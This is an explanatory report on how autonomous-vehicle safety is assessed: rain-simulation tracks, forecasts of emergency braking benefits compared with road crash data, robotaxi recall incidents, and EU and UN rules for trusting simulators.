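A paired test is fair only if the conditions are the same on both sides, and a shared label such as "drizzle" doesn't guarantee that. In *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a test track where overhead nozzles spray water onto a single lane. The spray wets real sensors, unlike rain in a computer model, but it is still meant to imitate natural rain.

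The researchers set the system to "drizzle" and measured the rain at 45 points in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. They compared the straight paths that a car or sensor might take along the lane. The average intensity on a path ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm per hour. Two neighbouring paths, about half a metre apart, averaged 11.3 and 6.4 mm per hour.

The drops also differed from those in natural rain, where larger drops fall faster. In parts of the sprayed area, many drops were small and slow, and there was little connection between size and speed. The places with the most rain were not generally those with the most realistic drops.

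Xia and colleagues next pointed a lidar, a laser scanner, at a dummy 20 metres away and compared the results with recordings from real rain of similar intensity. On two of the wettest paths, the number of laser points returned from the dummy and the strength of the reflections were near or below the bottom of the range for real rain. On the driest path, the dummy returned far more points than in real rain, even though the drops there were the most realistic. In two tests both recorded as "drizzle", a perception system might miss the dummy on one path and detect it easily on another.

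The two best paths had fairly steady rain and lidar readings closer to those in real rain. The study covered only one spray setting at one site and did not test whether a car would drive differently. But Xia and colleagues cite similar problems elsewhere. At a German test site, rain set to 10, 25 and 50 mm per hour averaged about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. In another experiment, a lidar's view of its target got worse as the rain setting increased but partly recovered at the highest setting, 120 mm per hour, apparently because the operators had changed the nozzles.

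Engineers who copy only the nominal intensity into a simulator could therefore blame the simulator for a difference caused by the nozzles. They could also tune its sensor model to match the sprayed rain and make it less accurate for natural rain. To avoid both mistakes, they need to measure the rain along the sensors' line of sight and check the sensor readings against recordings from natural rain.

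## Forecasts made by simulation and what the road later showed

Paired tests compare individual drives, while a forecast predicts how much a technology will reduce crashes once people use it. Researchers can later check that prediction against crash records. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), in which a car brakes by itself when it is about to hit something ahead, has the longest record of such forecasts. AEB is driver assistance, not an automated driving system (ADS), but researchers forecast its effects in much the same way.

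### How researchers make a forecast

In 2012, carmakers, insurers, research institutes and universities, most of them European, formed P.E.A.R.S. (Prospective Effectiveness Assessment for Road Safety) to agree on a common method. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has since published two documents on the subject, both numbered 21934. *Road vehicles — Prospective safety performance assessment of pre-crash technology by virtual simulation* (ISO, 2021) gives an overview of the method. The second part (ISO, 2024) contains guidelines meant to make results comparable across assessments and simulation tools.

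Researchers first decide what to estimate and choose a baseline, which is a set of crashes or a stretch of traffic without the new technology. They simulate the same situations with and without the technology and compare the crashes or injuries. Then they weight the results to represent a whole region.

Anderson, Doecke and colleagues, in *Potential Benefits of Autonomous Emergency Braking Based on In-Depth Crash Reconstruction*, started with 104 crashes that investigators had examined near Adelaide, Australia. For each one, they calculated how fast the car would have been going at the point of impact if it had had AEB:

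impact speed = √(initial speed² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance)

Suppose a car approaches a stationary one at 20 m/s (45 mph). If automatic emergency braking starts 20 metres away, one second from impact at that speed, and slows the car at 0.8 g (7.8 m/s²), the car still hits at 9.3 m/s (21 mph). If braking starts two seconds from impact, the car stops in time. At an initial speed of 10 m/s, one second is enough.

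Anderson and colleagues converted the impact speeds into risks of injury and death, then weighted the results by the mix of crashes in New South Wales. They forecast 20% to 25% fewer fatal crashes and 25% to 35% fewer injury crashes, assuming the systems always worked.

The weighting makes the forecast depend heavily on a few reconstructions. Rear-end crashes made up 31.5% of injury crashes on New South Wales roads with limits of 70 to 90 km/h, but the sample contained only one such crash. If AEB worked unusually well or badly in that one case, the error would affect almost a third of the forecast for those roads.

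### BMW's simulated traffic

An automated driving function controls the car all the time, not just in the last second before a crash, so replaying old crashes would miss much of its effect. In *Prospective safety assessment of highly automated driving functions using stochastic traffic simulation*, Wang, Fahrenkrog and colleagues describe how BMW instead generates its baseline from simulated highway traffic.

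The simulated humans follow what BMW calls a stochastic cognitive model. At each step, the model calculates what a driver can see, given where they are looking, and identifies the situation using what the driver remembers from earlier steps. It then selects an action, such as braking or changing lanes, and converts it into pedal and steering movements. The model includes randomness, so two drivers in the same situation may react at different times or in different ways. The researchers set the model's values using road trials, driving-simulator studies, traffic data and accident data.

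BMW uses this traffic in two ways. The first resembles a randomised medical trial. The simulator creates many short versions of a dangerous situation, and the test vehicle has the automated function in some and a simulated human driver in others. Wang and colleagues tried this with an obstacle that appears suddenly in the lane and with a traffic jam ahead, and the automated function was safer in both. The second is a virtual field test, a longer drive from ordinary starting conditions, much like Waymo's virtual deployments.

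The method also counts the system's unnecessary actions. The researchers adapt a measure from medicine, the "number needed to treat", which here means the total number of actions the system takes divided by the number that were needed. If a system brakes 1,000 times and only 50 are necessary, the ratio is 20, and each of the other 950 could cause a rear-end collision. People may also cut in closely in front of automated cars if they learn that the cars always give way. A forecast that counts only prevented crashes would leave out both effects.

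As at Mcity, the result depends on how realistic the simulated humans are. Wang and colleagues call validity the central requirement, but their automated function existed only in simulation, so there was no road record to confirm the result.

### Emergency braking on the road

Kusano and Gabler (2012), in *Safety Benefits of Forward Collision Warning, Brake Assist, and Autonomous Braking Systems*, simulated how 1,396 real US rear-end crashes would have gone if the driver had had one of three systems. The first only warned the driver, the second also strengthened the driver's braking, and the third could also brake by itself. The crashes came from a national sample of cases in which at least one vehicle needed a tow, and represented 1.1 million crashes.

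The forecast was that these systems would prevent 3.2% to 7.7% of the crashes, with the most complete system preventing the most. They would also make many of the remaining crashes less severe, so the number of belted drivers with moderate to fatal injuries would fall by 29% to 50%. A later dissertation, *Methodology for Determining Crash and Injury Reduction from Emerging Crash Prevention Systems*, increased the sample to 2,459 crashes and found nearly the same reductions, 3.4% to 7.2% in crashes and 32% to 55% in injured drivers.

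Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, used police-reported crashes in 22 US states from 2010 to 2014 to compare cars that had these systems as optional extras with the same models without them. Cars with a warning and automatic braking ran into the back of other vehicles 50% less often. IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* gives the reduction in injury crashes as 56%.

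The newest large studies come from PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and NHTSA. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states and found a 49% reduction. A follow-up on injuries, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), used the same data. The forecasts and results compare as follows:

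| Reduction | Kusano and Gabler's forecast | Cicchino | PARTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes, warning only | 3.2% | 27% | Not studied |
| Rear-end crashes, with automatic braking | 7.7% | 50% | 49% |
| Injuries, warning only | 29% | 20% | Not studied |
| Injuries, with automatic braking | 50% | 56% | 55% |

The forecast for crashes prevented by the full system was too low by a factor of more than six, but the injury forecast was close. The injury figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the forecast counted injured drivers and the road studies counted crashes in which anyone was hurt. For crashes with a serious or fatal injury, PARTS found a smaller reduction, 42%, which is still within the range Kusano and Gabler predicted.

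PARTS had no mileage for individual cars, so it compared how often cars hit the vehicle in front with how often another vehicle hit them from behind. AEB should affect front crashes much more than rear ones. If cars without AEB hit 100 vehicles for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with AEB hit 51 for every 100, the estimated reduction is 49%.

This method would exaggerate the benefit if AEB's sudden braking caused more cars to be hit from behind. That doesn't seem to be a large problem, because NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* (PARTS) reports that a separate analysis using each vehicle's mileage found a 50% reduction, compared with 48% from the crash-based method. Another bias makes the benefit look smaller, because PARTS knew whether a car had AEB but not whether the driver had switched it off.

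The systems have also improved. In the January study, the reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for 2021 to 2023. The November report's detailed results match these figures (45.5% and 51.6%), although its summary gives 44% and 53%. This improvement can't explain the forecast's error, because reductions were just as large for the cars in Cicchino's study, which were already on the road by 2014.

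### Why the forecast was too low

The most obvious explanation is that Kusano and Gabler used tow-away crashes, while the road studies included minor ones. Faster crashes are harder to prevent. By the braking formula above, a car that brakes at 0.8 g one second before impact can avoid hitting a stationary car only if it was going less than about 35 mph.

A simple calculation shows how much this would have to explain. In the 2022 national street data, about 43% of vehicles in police-reported crashes were in crashes where a vehicle needed a tow. If AEB prevented 7.7% of tow-away rear-end crashes and 49% of all rear-end crashes, it must have prevented about 80% of the milder ones:

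0.43 × 7.7% + 0.57 × 80% ≈ 49%

Rear-end crashes may need a tow less often than other kinds. If only 25% of them did, automatic emergency braking (AEB) would still have to prevent 63% of the milder crashes.

The PARTS data, which divide crashes by injury rather than by towing, don't show such a steep difference. The published counts imply that crashes with no injury, or only a possible one, fell by about 49%. Crashes with suspected minor injuries fell by 57% and those with serious or fatal injuries by 42%. If severity explained most of the gap, the mildest group should have had by far the largest reduction.

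This evidence isn't conclusive. A car can need a tow when nobody is hurt, and PARTS cannot distinguish a serious crash that AEB prevented from one that it turned into a minor crash. AEB may also have made some crashes too minor for anyone to report to police. The simulation would still count these crashes, but the road data would not include them, so the road studies could show a larger reduction even if the simulated physics was accurate.

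The drivers' response to warnings probably explains more of the gap. With a warning alone, the forecast was 3.2% and the result was 27%, a difference of about 24 percentage points. The difference for the full system was 42 points, so more than half of the gap was already present when the system only warned the driver, whose response the researchers had to model.

The rest appeared when the car helped with the braking. Brake assist and automatic braking together added 4.5 points in the simulation but 23 on the road. This split is approximate because the road figures come from different groups of cars. But Cicchino also studied a Volvo system that worked at up to 19 mph and braked without first warning the driver. It reduced rear-end crashes by 43%, so a poor model of how people respond to warnings can't be the whole explanation.

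Forecasts also depend greatly on the system's design. In *Fleetwide Safety Benefits of Production Forward Collision and Lane Departure Warning Systems*, Kusano, Gabler and Gorman (2014) used government track tests to model 16 real warning systems. They estimated that the systems would prevent between 9% and 53% of rear-end crashes. Earlier warnings prevented more, and some systems lost much of their benefit because they didn't work at low speeds.

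The 27% reduction in crashes that Cicchino found for warnings falls inside that range, but the range is so wide that many other results would have too. Kusano and colleagues also expected injuries to fall by more than crashes (19% to 60%), but on the road injuries fell by less (20%). IIHS found this surprising, because insurance data had shown large reductions in injury claims for cars with warnings.

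*Prospects for the Collision-Free Car* (2013) provides the strongest evidence that design matters, because it used only tow-away crashes. It simulated 977 collisions with stationary vehicles and compared five systems modelled on 2011 cars. The Volvo model prevented 79% to 92% of the crashes and the BMW model 11% to 14%, so forecasts based on tow-away crashes are not always below 10%. The VW model prevented more crashes (19%) than the BMW model but fewer driver injuries (15%, compared with 21% to 25%).

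However, the high forecasts may still have been wrong. Stationary vehicles are only one kind of rear-end hazard, and no road study has isolated these five designs in the same crashes. Kusano and Gabler's forecast was for one example system, so it could have been reasonable for that system and still have poorly predicted how the cars people bought would perform.

Some of the benefit on the road may have come from adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, rather than from AEB. IIHS notes that nearly all the cars with the systems Cicchino studied also had it, apart from some Honda Accords and most of the Volvos with the low-speed system. Adaptive cruise control could have prevented some of the emergencies that the simulations started from.

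The PARTS results also allow a partial check of Anderson and colleagues' forecast. PARTS found that AEB designed to detect pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes with them by only 8.5%. If the US reductions applied to New South Wales, having fewer rear-end and pedestrian crashes would cut injury crashes by 5% to 18%, depending on the speed limit. The rest of the forecast 25% to 35% reduction would have to come from crashes at intersections, head-on crashes and collisions with fixed objects, which the PARTS estimates for AEB don't cover.

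### Why driverless fleets are harder to check

Waymo has published more about its simulations than most companies, but its main publications don't include a similar comparison of forecasts with later results on the road. Neither the Chandler study nor *Simulation City* gives a predicted crash rate.

The closest thing to a forecast is Waymo's partly simulated crash rate from Phoenix in 2019. Waymo never presented it as a forecast, and the software has changed a lot since, so the later driverless record can't be used to test it.

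The most basic obstacle is that outsiders can't test unpublished forecasts, and companies have little reason to publish them. If the fleet does worse than predicted, the forecast becomes evidence against the company, and if the fleet does much better, customers and regulators may trust the simulator less.

Software updates also make forecasts hard to check, because a forecast applies to one version and the public totals combine many. If a company forecasts 0.6 crashes per million miles and the fleet's record after several updates is 0.3, the totals don't show whether the simulator was too pessimistic or the new software is better.

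Expanding to new areas can make an accurate simulator look wrong. Suppose it correctly predicts 0.5 crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 1.0 downtown. The company plans to drive 80% of its miles in the suburbs, so it publishes an overall forecast of 0.6. Downtown demand is higher than expected, so the fleet drives 70% of its miles there. Its overall crash rate is then 0.85, which is 42% above the forecast.

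### A fair test of a forecast

Before the fleet starts driving, the company should publish its forecast or deposit it with a regulator or other outside body, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results. The forecast should name the software version and define the outcome exactly, for example a crash in which an airbag opens in any vehicle. The AEB comparison was hard to interpret partly because the forecast and the road studies counted different crashes.

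The company should also give a separate rate for each type of road and place instead of a single total. Once the fleet has driven, an outside analyst can match the forecast to its actual mileage:

predicted crashes = Σ(*fᵢ* × *mᵢ*)

Here *fᵢ* is the published rate for one type of road in one area, and *mᵢ* is the number of miles, in millions, that the fleet drove there with that version of the software. In the example above, 30 million miles in the suburbs and 70 million downtown give 15 + 70 = 85 predicted crashes, the number expected if the simulator was right. The comparison excludes miles and crashes in places the forecast did not cover.

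A responsible company would fix a dangerous fault in its software even if that interrupted a test. If it has to release a new version, it can publish a new forecast and record each version's miles separately. Analysts can still add up the crashes predicted for all versions and compare them with the total number that occurred. This would test how accurate the simulator is on average, but a forecast that was too high for one version could offset one that was too low for another.

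The company must also say in advance how large an error it would accept. Suppose it says that the forecast will be right to within a factor *k*. A strict test would require the whole 95% confidence interval for actual crashes divided by predicted crashes to lie between 1/*k* and *k*. For a perfect forecast to have an 80% chance of passing, the fleet needs approximately this many crashes:

number of crashes = (3.24 ÷ ln *k*)²

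The 3.24 is the sum of 1.96, for the 95% interval, and 1.28, for the 80% chance of passing. At Waymo's overall rates through June 2026, the fleet would have to drive these distances, in millions of miles:

| Acceptable error | Crashes needed | Any injury | Any airbag | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 22 | 33 | 76 | 2,000 |
| Factor of 1.5 | 64 | 96 | 221 | 5,800 |
| Factor of 1.25 | 211 | 315 | 728 | 19,000 |

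Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it could test a forecast of injury crashes to within a factor of two in about two months, and a forecast of airbag crashes in four or five months. Testing a forecast of serious injuries would take about ten years, far longer than any software version is likely to stay in use. Testing a forecast for a single new city also takes longer than testing one for the whole fleet. Waymo's 21.1 million miles in Austin produced about 11 injury crashes, half the number needed for even the loosest test.

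A simulator could pass without being useful. Waymo's injury crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, with an average of 0.67. A guess of 0.67 for every city would be within a factor of 1.3 each time. The analyst should therefore score a simple forecast like this, based only on road data from before the test, alongside the simulator's. If the simulator's forecast isn't closer to the actual result, the company could have made an equally good one from its existing crash record.

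## Incidents involving vehicles, roads and conditions that testing had not covered well

Crash records and simulated forecasts mostly describe familiar driving. The incidents below involved less familiar situations, such as encountering an articulated bus or driving in a city whose traffic lights were out. Most of the details come from recall reports, which companies file with NHTSA when they find a safety defect. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update that the company has already installed.

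These documents rarely mention simulation. Companies often write that they "validated" a fix without describing how, and none says whether it had simulated the situation before the incident. The documents therefore don't show that simulation missed any of these cases. A company may never have simulated the situation, or its software may have passed in simulation and then failed on the road.

### An articulated bus and a towed pickup

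On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit the back of an articulated city bus at about 10 mph, causing minor damage and no injuries. The bus had two sections connected by a flexible joint. The car's software detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then blocked the car's view of the front one, and within a few seconds the bus slowed down. As Cruise explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

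Cruise updated all 300 affected systems within two days. *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* says that Cruise tested and validated the update, but not whether it did so in simulation. Cruise did use simulation to investigate how rare the fault was. It found that similar collisions were extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions, because the crash depended on the exact positions of the vehicles, the car's speed and the moment the bus slowed.

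Cruise adds that its cars had driven over a million driverless miles with no other collision of this kind. However, only the miles from the ten weeks before the crash are relevant, because a software release on January 12 introduced the fault.

Waymo's cars made a different prediction error in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. A tow truck in the centre turn lane was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo approaching from behind in that lane clipped the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

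In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo says its software may wrongly predict the motion of a towed vehicle that stays at an angle to the tow truck and doesn't follow directly behind it. The company began updating its 444 cars on December 20. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) mentions "rigorously testing, and validating a fix" but not simulation.

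The second collision makes it unlikely that the first was a fluke, such as a momentary sensor fault. But both cars hit the same pickup, so two collisions are no better than one for estimating how often robotaxis meet such an obstacle.

### A utility pole in an alley

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo was driving to pick up a passenger when it hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. According to The Robot Report, the alley had poles on both sides, level with the road instead of on a kerb.

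The car's perception software had given the pole a low "damage score", apparently a rating of how much harm hitting it would do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a crash also required three other conditions: the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface, the pole stood in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided. A rubbish bin beside the pole might have prevented the collision, so tests in a cluttered alley could have missed the fault.

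Waymo updated the software and the map for all 672 cars by June 6. It calls the software update "fully-validated" without mentioning simulation. To reproduce the crash, a simulation would need the original map and the car's own perception software, not just a list of nearby objects.

### Stopped school buses in Austin

School buses are common, but drivers must follow a special rule around them. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals and stay stopped until the signals are off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses, then drove past while the signals were still on.

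In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the behaviour to a software release dated August 20. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do, so a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

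Waymo updated all 3,067 cars by November 17, after what it calls "successful validation", but again did not say whether the validation included simulation. To be useful, a simulation of this fault would have to run until the bus had switched off its signals. The cars usually slowed or stopped first, so software could pass an eight-second scenario even if it would have driven on just after the scenario ended.

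According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed that the updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers do. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district's total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News.

At least one of the later incidents also involved human error. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it. On January 12, a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.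 A simulation could have produced this failure only if engineers had included wrong answers from remote assistants as well as the driving software.

*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. The problem continued, but the fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, since the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period since the fix is much longer. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time and a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.

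### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymos that stopped at dark traffic lights and failed to cross. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before it proceeds, and so many cars did this at once that a backlog built up. Some held up traffic while they waited. Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

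This can happen even if every car handles the intersection correctly. Suppose 20 remote assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. They can keep up with 30 requests a minute, but at 50 the queue grows by 10 a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to answer, a delay that would not appear in a simulation of one car at one dark signal.

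Waymo says its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. Its fix was to start giving the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross more decisively. It also promised better emergency procedures. It does not mention simulating the outage or the fix.

Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to move certain cars first. A simulation would have to include the whole fleet to test for this. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

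### Freeway construction and flood water

The best-documented case from 2026 involves freeway construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix once on April 11 and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding another hazard, or both.

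Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated the software in June. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car if it might be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on June 25. Its report to NHTSA does not describe any tests of the update, in simulation or otherwise.

Even after the update, three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). California banned the company's cars from freeways from November 11 (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving in the rest of the country (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

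*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo has since recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the company was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane problem.

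Another recall in 2026 followed an incident on April 20, when an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, but slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo narrowed the ODD the same day, keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding while it worked on a permanent remedy. The report doesn't say whether Waymo simulated these restrictions.

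### What the incidents can prove

A single incident proves that a situation can occur and that one version of the software handled it badly. If the same kind of incident happens again after a fix, the fix was incomplete.

One incident is very weak evidence of how often the problem occurs. If a fleet has one collision of a certain kind in a million miles, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 per million miles, so the upper limit is more than 200 times the lower. The interval is also valid only if the analyst decided what to count before the collision happened. Rates calculated only for kinds of crash that have just made the news will tend to be too high.

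More incidents don't always make an estimated incident rate much more precise, because cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same place. Waymo's 13 entries into construction zones in the spring of 2026 happened on three days. If all 13 were independent, the top of the 95% interval for their rate would be about three times the bottom. If each day's entries shared a cause, there were only three independent events, and the top would be 14 times the bottom.

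To judge the school bus violations, we need to know how many times the cars met a stopped bus, but none of the published accounts gives that number. Twenty-four violations would be terrible in 100 encounters but might be better than human driving in 100,000. On January 12, five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo, but investigators chose that scene because a Waymo was involved, so it can't be used to estimate how often human drivers pass stopped buses. The bus also had cameras to record vehicles that passed it illegally. A district without such cameras would probably report fewer violations even if the cars drove the same way.

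The incidents also can't show whether a fleet is safer than human drivers overall, because they have little or no effect on the crash rates used for that comparison. The collisions with the bus, the pickup and the pole were minor, and the construction and school-bus recalls involved no reported collisions.

### Turning an incident into simulated scenarios

Cruise has described only part of what it did with the bus collision, but a sound way to turn it into a test would be as follows:

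1. Engineers rebuild the scene from the car's recordings. They include the seconds before the front of the bus disappeared from view, because the error depended on what the software had detected earlier.
2. They run the software version that crashed. If it now brakes in time, the simulation is missing something important, and a pass by the new version would prove very little.
3. They vary the positions, the car's speed and the moment when the bus slows, to find out which combinations cause a collision.
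4. They run the new version on all these combinations and on ordinary encounters with buses, to check that it doesn't brake for buses that pose no danger.
5. They keep the scenarios and run them again before every later release.

The last step matters because new software can introduce faults in situations older versions handled well, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with school buses. A simulation also needs accurate data about whatever was unusual. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo worked with the school district to collect data on various light patterns and conditions. Waymo doesn't say whether it used the data in simulation.

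The share of these scenarios that end in a collision is not a crash rate, because some scenarios are more common on real roads than others. Suppose engineers combine five bus positions, five car speeds and five braking times, and the old software crashes in 6 of the 125 combinations (4.8%). If the cars meet a bus like this 200 times per million miles, and those six combinations make up 1 in 1,000 of these encounters, the correct prediction is 0.2 collisions per million miles. Treating all the combinations as equally likely would predict 9.6.

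### The problem with adding only known failures

Incident scenarios can also distort a simulation benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 scenarios in the same proportions as real traffic, and the software fails 2 of them. After an incident, the developer adds 200 variations that the old software fails every time, although such situations make up only 1 in 100,000 on the road. The developer then writes two possible fixes. Both pass all 200 new scenarios, but the second makes the car brake too readily in ordinary traffic:

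| Software | Failures in 1,000 ordinary scenarios | Failures in 200 incident scenarios | Overall failure rate in the benchmark | Failure rate weighted to real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2 | 200 | 16.8% | 0.201% |
| First fix | 2 | 0 | 0.17% | 0.200% |
| Second fix | 6 | 0 | 0.50% | 0.600% |

In the benchmark, the first fix seems to make the software about 100 times more reliable, but on the road it would prevent only about one failure in 200. The second fix cuts the benchmark's failure rate from 16.8% to 0.50%, but it would roughly triple the number of failures on the road. The first fix may still be well worth making if the rare failure could kill someone.

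Comparisons between companies can go wrong in the same way. If a benchmark consists mainly of one company's past failures, that company's old software will do badly, and a competitor's may do better only because it has different weaknesses. Once the company has fixed the faults, its new software will pass nearly every scenario. Those passes are weak evidence of how the software would handle new situations, because the company used the same scenarios to write the fixes.

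Developers can avoid much of this by reporting the incident scenarios separately, as a check that old faults have not returned, and estimating failure rates from scenarios weighted to match real traffic. They can also ask someone outside the team to write more variations and keep them secret until the fix is finished. If the new software passes the original bus scenarios but fails when a tram or a lorry with a trailer hides its own front section, the developer has fixed only the bus case, not the general problem.

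## What regulators require before they accept simulated results

A company seeking approval for a driverless vehicle may submit thousands of simulated drives as evidence, and the regulator has to decide how far to trust them. The EU has the most detailed published method for this. The UN has written similar rules for much of the world. The United States has no federal approval stage at which officials would judge a simulator.

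### The EU's credibility assessment

In the EU, a manufacturer needs type approval, an official decision that a vehicle design meets the rules, before it can sell the vehicle. For automated driving systems, the European Commission set out in Regulation 2022/1426 how authorities should assess any simulator that a manufacturer uses as evidence. The result is an "envelope", the range of uses for which the simulator's output may count. (The EU amended the regulation in March 2026. This account follows the 2022 text.)

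Suppose a company wants to use simulation to show that its driverless shuttle stops for pedestrians at speeds up to 50 km/h. It first documents what the simulation is meant to show, what it assumes (a dry road, for example), and which scenarios the company will use to validate it. The authority examines the simulation more closely the more its results influence the automated driving system (ADS) and the worse the consequences of an error would be. Some minor tools do not need the full assessment.

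The manufacturer must also show that it has trained both the people who validate the simulator and the people who use it. The authority mainly checks procedures, and may not replace the manufacturer's judgement of its staff's competence with its own.

Before comparing a simulator with reality, engineers verify that it solves its own equations correctly by looking for coding mistakes and numerical errors. At 50 km/h the shuttle travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so a simulator that updates ten times a second might put it in slightly the wrong place. If halving the time step noticeably changes the result, the step was too long.

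Sensitivity analysis, which the regulation treats as part of verification, finds the settings that most affect the simulation's results. For example, the shuttle stops from 50 km/h in 13.8 metres if it brakes at 7 m/s², but needs 15.3 metres if the brakes are 10% weaker. Braking strength is therefore a critical setting, and the company has to calibrate it carefully and state how uncertain its value is.

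In validation, the company compares the simulator's results with real measurements, such as how often the sensors detect a pedestrian, the shuttle's position over time or the moment it starts braking. The company chooses what to measure and how closely the results must match, but must justify that tolerance for the purpose of the test. It then works out how all known uncertainties affect the results and adds safety margins where necessary. It must also keep every simulator version that produced evidence for the approval.

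The company must document its calibration procedure and its validation data, but the credibility rules don't require different data for each. A simulator could therefore match the track tests because engineers had tuned it to those same tests.

The company may also choose which parts to validate, as long as it covers "one or more" of the individual components, the vehicle model, the sensor model and the integrated system. Even with good models of the brakes and the camera, the simulated shuttle may not stop where the real one does, because small delays can build up between the models. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticizes the EU rules and four other frameworks for assessing models one at a time and offering no established way to combine the results. The authority may run physical tests of the complete toolchain, which would help, but it doesn't have to.

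### The UN's two regulations

The UN's vehicle-standards forum, WP.29, approved two closely related texts in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, but their legal effects differ.

One is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries agree to consider for their own law. According to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), twelve parties, including the United States, China, the EU, Japan and the UK, voted to establish it on 24 June. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

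The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals. In early December 2026 it is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it should take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

Both texts use a method the UN calls multi-pillar. Simulation covers many variations of a situation, track tests check selected ones with a real vehicle, and road tests expose the vehicle to real traffic. The manufacturer combines the results in a safety case, a structured argument that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. Under No. 185, as quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, assessors judge "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars". Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, says a gap in one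 kind of test must be justified or filled by another kind of test.

An amendment to the global text, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, requires the manufacturer to document each simulation toolchain's scope and identify its limitations. Assessors can also ask for confirmatory tests. According to a European Commission explanation of the draft, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, these tests may be virtual if they are within the toolchain's scope and capability. That saves time, but a second run in the same simulator can't reveal an error in the simulator.

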